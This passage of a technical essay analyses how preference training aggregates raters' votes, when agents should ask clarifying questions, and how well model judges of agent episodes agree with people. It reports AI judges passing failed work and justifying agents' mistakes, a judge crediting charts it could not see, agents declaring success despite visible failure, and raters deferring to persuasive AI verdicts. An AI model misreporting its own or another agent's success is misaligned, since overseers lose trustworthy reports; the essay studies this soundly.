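For a household robot, the personal models may be more useful than the vote. After a few comparisons, the robot could learn that one person means "within arm's reach" by "near" and that another doesn't want cups on the armrest.

### The vote inside ordinary preference training

Most teams fit a single Bradley–Terry reward model to all raters' choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this model ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average probability that raters prefer it to each of the alternatives.

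Suppose five people compare three places for the cup. Three can easily stand up and slightly prefer the coffee table to the armrest. The other two use wheelchairs and can hardly reach the coffee table. Everybody ranks the kitchen counter last. The last row uses assumed ratings to show how much each placement matters to them. The first three people rate the coffee table 10 and the armrest 9, the two wheelchair users rate the coffee table 1 and the armrest 10, and everybody rates the counter 0.

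| | Coffee table | Armrest | Kitchen counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred to the coffee table by | – | 40% | 0% |
| Preferred to the armrest by | 60% | – | 0% |
| Preferred to the counter by | 100% | 100% | – |
| Borda count | 80% | 70% | 0% |
| Average rating | 6.4 | 9.4 | 0 |

The coffee table gets the highest score, so training teaches the robot to put cups where two of the five people can hardly reach them. Using the armrest would barely inconvenience the majority, but the choices don't show how strongly anyone prefers one spot over another. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that uses only such choices can always recover the ranking by average benefit. Ordinary training does recover it when the hidden differences act like the same random noise on every option.

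The minority can sometimes win. Suppose the two wheelchair users can reach the counter more easily than the coffee table and rank it second. The coffee table's Borda count falls to 60%, and the armrest wins with 70%, although three of the five people prefer the coffee table to both alternatives. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists as a known weakness that the rule can reject an option that beats every other one head to head. Without the counter in the comparisons, the coffee table would have won by three votes to two. The result therefore depends partly on which other attempts the agent happened to make.

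Raters can also exploit the rule. If the three who favour the coffee table falsely ranked the armrest below the counter, the armrest's count would fall to 40% and the coffee table would win again. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but users who rate their own agent might.

The proof assumes that raters compare every pair of options equally often, that there is unlimited data, and that the model can give any option any score. Agent data can be far from meeting these assumptions. DeepMind's Playhouse model, for example, compared only moments within the same episode, so the Borda count is at best a rough guide to what it learned.

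Asking for ratings instead of choices would preserve the strength of people's preferences, since fitting a model to ratings recovers their average. This works only if people use the scale in the same way. It also gives the most influence to people with the most extreme views, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

### Asking before acting

An agent can often prevent raters from disagreeing by asking what the person meant. If Resy has no table free, the agent can ask whether OpenTable would do. The user's answer resolves the ambiguity and becomes part of the recording, so the raters no longer have to guess.

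Questions have a cost, and an agent that asks about everything is tiresome. Suppose the agent's best guess at the meaning is right with probability $q$, a correct result is worth 1 to the user, a wrong one does harm $h$, and a question costs $c$. If the answer always clears up the doubt, asking is worthwhile when

$$(1-q)(1+h) > c$$

Let $c$ be 0.1. If the robot is 60% sure what "near me" means and a wrong guess does no harm, the left side is 0.4, so it should ask. If it is 97% sure, the left side is 0.03, so it should put the cup down without asking. But if an agent is 97% sure about a purchase it can't undo, and a mistake does five times as much harm as a correct purchase does good, the left side is 0.18, so it should still ask.

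Training and scoring methods often discourage agents from asking clarifying questions. DeepMind's setters were replayed from recordings, so they couldn't answer, and automated judges can penalise such questions. Zhang and colleagues had a language model score responses to unclear requests out of 10. Responses that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48, and those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. In an existing benchmark, they also found six unclear requests where one of the chatbots had asked a question instead of answering. The judge marked that chatbot as the loser in five of them.

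If a team wants agents to ask which reading is meant, it needs a setter, live or simulated, who can answer during the episode. It should have raters judge the final result against that answer and separately record whether the question was necessary.

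## Can a model replace some of the raters?

Most of the remedies so far need more human verdicts, such as a second opinion on every success or fresh raters for a new wording. A model that reads the instruction and the recording can judge every episode, usually much more cheaply than a person. Teams normally check whether its verdicts are good enough by comparing them with human verdicts, but people disagree with one another.

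### How a model judges an episode

The simplest model judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the instruction and the screenshots and returns a verdict with reasons. Long recordings are difficult to judge because only one of several dozen screenshots may show the mistake.

Rosset and colleagues compare three designs for a model that judges web agents. The judge from the WebVoyager benchmark reads all the screenshots and the agent's final answer, but not the list of actions. WebJudge reads the actions and a few screenshots that seem relevant, but not the final answer, which the agent may have made up. Microsoft's own Universal Verifier first writes a rubric from the instruction alone. It rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and keeps the most relevant few for each. Then it scores the rubric twice, once from the agent's text and once with the screenshots, to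 reveal claims that the screenshots don't support. Finally, it gives an outcome verdict. One recording with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 model calls.

### What to compare the model with

Suppose raters are each right on 88% of episodes and err independently. Two of them would agree on 79% of episodes, and a model of the same accuracy would agree with any one of them equally often. A model that was always right would agree with a single rater on 88%. A model that matches individual raters as often as they match each other is therefore about as accurate as one of them, unless the model and the raters make the same mistakes.

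The comparison is misleading if the two figures come from different measurements. The same model would match the majority verdict of three raters on 85% of episodes, while each of the three raters would match it on 89%, because each rater's own vote counts toward the majority. So judges of identical accuracy can score 79%, 85% or 89%, depending on the measurement.

Wu, Qu and colleagues (*R³*, 2026) trained a model to steer a robot with short instructions such as "move the blue cube right". A second model judged whether each instruction matched an expert's. To check such judges, three people and three models scored the same 100 instructions. The models matched the human majority on 90, 91 and 93 of them, and the people matched it on 94.7 on average.

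The people had an advantage because their own verdicts helped form the majority. If every item had a majority, an average of 94.7% means all three people agreed on 84 items and one dissented on the other 16. Two people then agreed on about 89% of items. The models' agreement with individual people must have been between 85% and 92%, depending on how many of their misses fell on the 16 disputed items. The researchers found that their own judge's mismatches were cases that people also found ambiguous, which suggests the true figure is in the upper part of that range. The models were probably about as good as a person at this task, but comparing two short instructions is much easier than judging a whole episode.

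Leaving out disputed episodes can also overstate how well a model agrees with people. In *Hippo* (2026), two people checked whether 200 apparent successes by web agents were genuine or lucky, and agreed on 195. *Hippo* excluded the five disagreements and one inconclusive case, and its model judge matched the people on 183 of the remaining 194 (94.3%). A yes-or-no judge agrees with exactly one of the two people on each disputed episode, so restoring those five lowers the model's average agreement with an individual person to about 93%, compared with 97.5% between the two people. Agreement also varied by type of task. The model matched every retained verdict on shopping and forum sites but only 84.6% on map tasks.

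The cleanest design compares the model separately with each person, who judges the same episodes without seeing its verdicts. *LocalLSTC* (2026) makes this comparison for each of two people who labelled 185 recordings. In *ANCHOR* (2026), people judged 100 recordings without seeing the model's verdicts and agreed with it on 87, with a 95% interval from 79% to 92%. Agreement of 87% would look good if two people agreed with each other on 80% of those recordings and poor if they agreed on 97%.

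### Does Microsoft's verifier agree with people as often as they agree with each other?

Rosset and colleagues claim that a model verifier agrees with human raters about as well as the raters agree with each other. Their evidence is 106 web episodes that Browserbase's raters judged twice, first unaided and then after reading the verifier's verdict and reasons. The paper's main results give a kappa of 0.58 between the verifier and the combined human verdict on outcome, compared with 0.57 between two unaided raters. But the 0.58 uses the verdicts that raters gave after seeing the verifier's.

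| Outcome verdicts | Raters unaided | After seeing the verifier's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters: agreement rate | 79.6% | 82.5% |
| Two raters: kappa | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Verifier and combined human verdict: agreement rate | 79% | 91% |
| Verifier and combined human verdict: kappa | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Human successes that the verifier failed | 62% | 35% |
| Human failures that the verifier passed | 5% | 4% |

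(The 0.58 is an average over three runs of the verifier, which probably explains why it differs from the 0.63 in the table.)

Seeing the verifier's verdict made the two raters agree more often, but their kappa fell. The kappa formula can be rearranged to give the agreement expected by chance:

$$P_e=\frac{P_o-\kappa}{1-\kappa}$$

Chance agreement $P_e$ is 0.226 / 0.43, or 52.6%, for the unaided verdicts and 0.295 / 0.47, or 62.8%, for the later ones. If both raters passed the same share of episodes $s$, then $P_e=s^2+(1-s)^2$, and $s$ fell from about 39% to about 25%. This matches the raters' changes of mind. Out of about 205 verdicts, they moved 31 from success to failure and three the other way, a net drop of 14 percentage points. With fewer successes, chance agreement rose by more than actual agreement did.

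The verifier matched the unaided human verdict on 79% of episodes, and the raters matched each other on 79.6%, but this is weaker support for Microsoft's claim than it seems. Most attempts were failures and the verifier passed only about 14% of episodes, so a strict judge was bound to match often. The combined human verdict was also stricter than the individual raters. Based on the published error rates, it counted about 28% of episodes as successes, so most split votes must have ended up as failures.

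The verifier does worse when compared with individual unaided raters. A judge that passes 14% of episodes and a rater who passes 39% can agree on at most about 76% of them, with a kappa of at most about 0.42. The claim therefore fails for unaided outcome verdicts, mainly because the verifier was much stricter than the people. Sampling error could explain part of the gap in kappa, because the 95% interval around 0.39 runs from about 0.16 to 0.62, but it can't plausibly explain the gap between the 14% and 39% pass rates.

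The claim is better supported on process. The verifier's kappa with the unaided process verdicts was 0.43, and the raters' kappa with each other was 0.45, or 0.36 when the team derived the raters' verdicts from rubric scores. Matching the raters' agreement with each other is a low standard, since they disagreed on more than a quarter of the episodes.

Rosset and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.64 for outcome on 140 episodes that in-house experts labelled. But they used that set to develop the verifier over 32 experiments, and the experts followed the same guidelines that shaped its design. The verifier would probably agree less with other people on new episodes.

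### Did the verifier correct the raters or persuade them?

Raters changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts after seeing the verifier's. If those changes corrected mistakes, the later verdicts are the better standard, and the 0.58 is a fair measure of the verifier. But if raters deferred to the verifier, the 0.58 partly measures its influence on them.

Some corrections were clearly real, such as the cheaper Porsche, described earlier, that a rater had overlooked. One rater also described a search for a weekly house cleaner in which the agent selected a "weekly" filter on one site but then recommended a cleaner from another source, with no evidence that this person offered weekly visits. Raters didn't accept every correction, though. The verifier must have contradicted at least about 50 of their roughly 80 success verdicts, and they withdrew 31 of those and stood by the rest.

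There is also good reason to suspect that raters defer to the model. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 people labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations, some unaided and others with labels suggested by a language model. The people who saw suggestions largely adopted them, felt more confident and worked no faster. When the researchers used these assisted labels as the answer key, the models' measured performance rose significantly. The Microsoft study used a similar procedure, although judging whether an agent bought the right product is less subjective than finding themes in a conversation.

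An AI's explanations can make people defer to it too much. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reviews a study of disinformation detection in which written explanations made non-experts more accurate but led them to trust the AI blindly when it was wrong. It also cites evidence that people working with an AI often do worse than the better of the two working alone.

The direction of the changes doesn't help to choose between the explanations. Nearly all of them went from success to failure, but the verifier was the stricter judge, so nearly all its objections were to successes. Three other tests would be more informative:

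- New raters could settle the 31 withdrawn successes without seeing any earlier verdict, with access to the websites if the pages still exist. If most of these episodes are failures, the verifier found real mistakes.
- The team could show raters deliberately wrong verdicts, with plausible reasons, on reference episodes. The share of correct verdicts that raters then abandon measures deference directly.
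- Another group could get a second look at the same recordings, with a pointer to the decisive screenshot but no verdict. If they change their minds about as often, the evidence persuaded them, and not the verifier's authority.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the same risk, that raters given a persuasive explanation may always defer to the AI. Its alternative is to collect the human and model verdicts separately and then combine them.

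### Judges that pass too much

The Universal Verifier is unusually strict, whereas earlier model judges mostly erred toward leniency. WebVoyager's judge also matched the agreement between people when its developers tested it, with a kappa of 0.70 on 300 tasks. But when Rosset and colleagues later ran it with a newer model on their own episodes, it passed about half of the failures.

| Judge and the model it runs on | False successes: in-house set | False successes: Browserbase set | False failures: in-house set | False failures: Browserbase set |
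|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 60% | 24% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 28% | 44% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 40% | 33% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 26% | 57% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 8% | 32% | 31% |

With a better model, the older judges were stricter but also rejected more real successes. The Browserbase columns favour the Universal Verifier because the raters read its reasons before giving their verdicts. The in-house columns also favour it because the team developed it on that set.

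The difference is large enough to matter for training. If an agent succeeds 5% of the time, the in-house error rates imply that only 8% of the episodes that the GPT-4o version of WebVoyager's judge passes are real successes, compared with 78% of those that the Universal Verifier passes.

Other tests from 2025 found similar leniency. Lù and colleagues ran 12 model judges on their expert-labelled web episodes. Of the episodes that the most precise judge passed, the experts counted 69.8% as successes. The benchmarks' own programmed checks did better on this measure, at 83.8%, but passed only 55.9% of the successes.

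Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) call this tendency "agreement bias" in *Let's Think in Two Steps*. They tested models on more than 1,200 episodes in which agents used websites and desktop software. Most models caught only about half of the failed website episodes, and often wrote reasoning that justified the agent's mistake. Asking the same model several times and taking the majority verdict didn't help, because the repeated answers shared the bias.

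Their remedy has two steps. The model first describes what success would look like, without seeing the attempt, and then judges the attempt against that description. With this method, Google's Gemini 2.5 caught 77% of failures instead of 54%, but it recognised only 75% of successes instead of 89%. Some of that loss may not be real, because the reference verdicts came from scripts, which could pass an agent that was told to buy the cheapest product and simply bought the first search result.

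Newer models still have this problem. In *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra controlled robots and decided for themselves when a task was finished. They frequently declared success when the failure was visible. These models were judging their own work, so a separate judge might do better.

Missing evidence can have the same effect. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at the data company Scale AI in which a model judged office documents. The judge could not see the charts in a financial memo but gave credit for them anyway, while writing that it "cannot verify specific data from rendered text". Once it could see charts, it caught one with a bar drawn in the wrong direction. The judge also gave three identical copies of another document scores of 0, 0.125 and 0.175. Teams can measure a model's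 consistency with the same repeat test they use for people.

### Combining a few human verdicts with many model verdicts

A team can correct for a model that judges too leniently or strictly without making the model more accurate. The model judges every episode and a person judges a random sample, which the team uses to measure how far the success rate based on the model's verdicts is from the one based on the person's. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, uses this idea to produce an estimate with a valid margin of error.

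Let $f_i$ be the model's verdict on episode $i$ and $y_i$ the human verdict, each 1 or 0. If the model judges $N$ episodes and people also judge a random $n$ of them, the estimated success rate is

$$\hat r=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} f_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{sample}}(y_i-f_i)$$

Suppose a model judges 2,000 episodes and passes 45% of them. A person judges 200 without seeing the model's verdicts:

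| | Person says success | Person says failure |
|---|---|---|
| Model says success | 72 | 20 |
| Model says failure | 8 | 100 |

In the sample, the model passed 92 episodes and the person 80, so the model overestimated the success rate by 6 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 45% − 6%, or 39%.

The margin of error has two parts, one from the model's average and one from the correction:

$$\text{standard error}=\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N}+\frac{\text{Var}(y-f)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.2475}{2000}+\frac{0.1364}{200}}=0.028$$

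The 95% interval is therefore 39% plus or minus 5.6 points. The 200 human verdicts alone would give 40% plus or minus 6.8 points, and a team would need about 300 human verdicts to match the precision of the combined estimate.

A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the model's verdicts by a factor $\lambda$ in both sums, so that a weak model counts for less. Here the best factor is about 0.64, which narrows the margin to 4.9 points, about what 380 human verdicts alone would give. Even with unlimited model verdicts, the 200 human verdicts would give no more precision than about 415 would alone, because the model and the person would still disagree on 14% of episodes.

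The gain depends on how often the model agrees with people. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 matched human preferences on 68% of about 55,000 pairs of chatbot answers. If a model matched people at that rate on yes-or-no verdicts, half of which were successes, 200 human verdicts combined with the model's would be worth about 145 without the model under the basic method, and about 227 with the tuned factor. The paper's solution is to use the model only on pairs where a classifier predicts that it will agree with people.

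The method needs a sample that represents all the episodes. Teams often want to send people the doubtful cases, or equal numbers of successes and failures, and must then weight the results to correct for the selection. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), people checked 480 episodes that a model had accepted and 480 that it had rejected, without seeing its scores. They judged 99.0% of the accepted episodes and 5.2% of the rejected ones to be full successes. Weighting the two groups by how often the model accepts episodes gave an overall agreement of 97.0% between the model and people. Choosing the next episode according to earlier human verdicts complicates the statistics further. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a version of the method for rankings that allows this.

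People in the sample must also judge without seeing the model's verdict, because the correction treats their verdicts as the standard. The verifier passed about 14% of the Browserbase episodes. Correcting that rate with the raters' unaided verdicts would raise it by 25 percentage points, but using the verdicts they gave after seeing the verifier's would raise it by only 11.

Prediction-powered inference improves the estimate of an agent's average, but it doesn't show which episodes the model got wrong, and a training signal needs a verdict on each episode. For those verdicts, a model can act as one more rater with its own error rates. With the in-house error rates, a success verdict from the Universal Verifier multiplies the odds of success by 68, while a failure verdict multiplies the odds of failure by only about 3.

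This suggests using such a model as a first filter. Suppose an agent succeeds on 50 of 1,000 attempts. The verifier would pass about 34 of the successes and 10 of the failures, so a person would have to watch only 44 episodes. If that person is right 88% of the time and doesn't share the verifier's errors, about 30 successes and one failure would remain. About 20 successes would be lost, and more if the unaided Browserbase raters were right, since the verifier failed 62% of the episodes that they had jointly counted as successes. To measure this loss, people would also have to judge a random sample of the rejected episodes. Mixing that sample with the accepted episodes would keep raters from guessing the verifier's verdict.

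Neither approach can establish what the instruction meant. If people disagree about whether a cup a metre away is "near", a model that gives the same answer every time only hides the disagreement. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) allows replacing human ratings where the stakes are low and the quality being judged is well defined, but keeps expert ratings as the standard for normative judgments such as safety.
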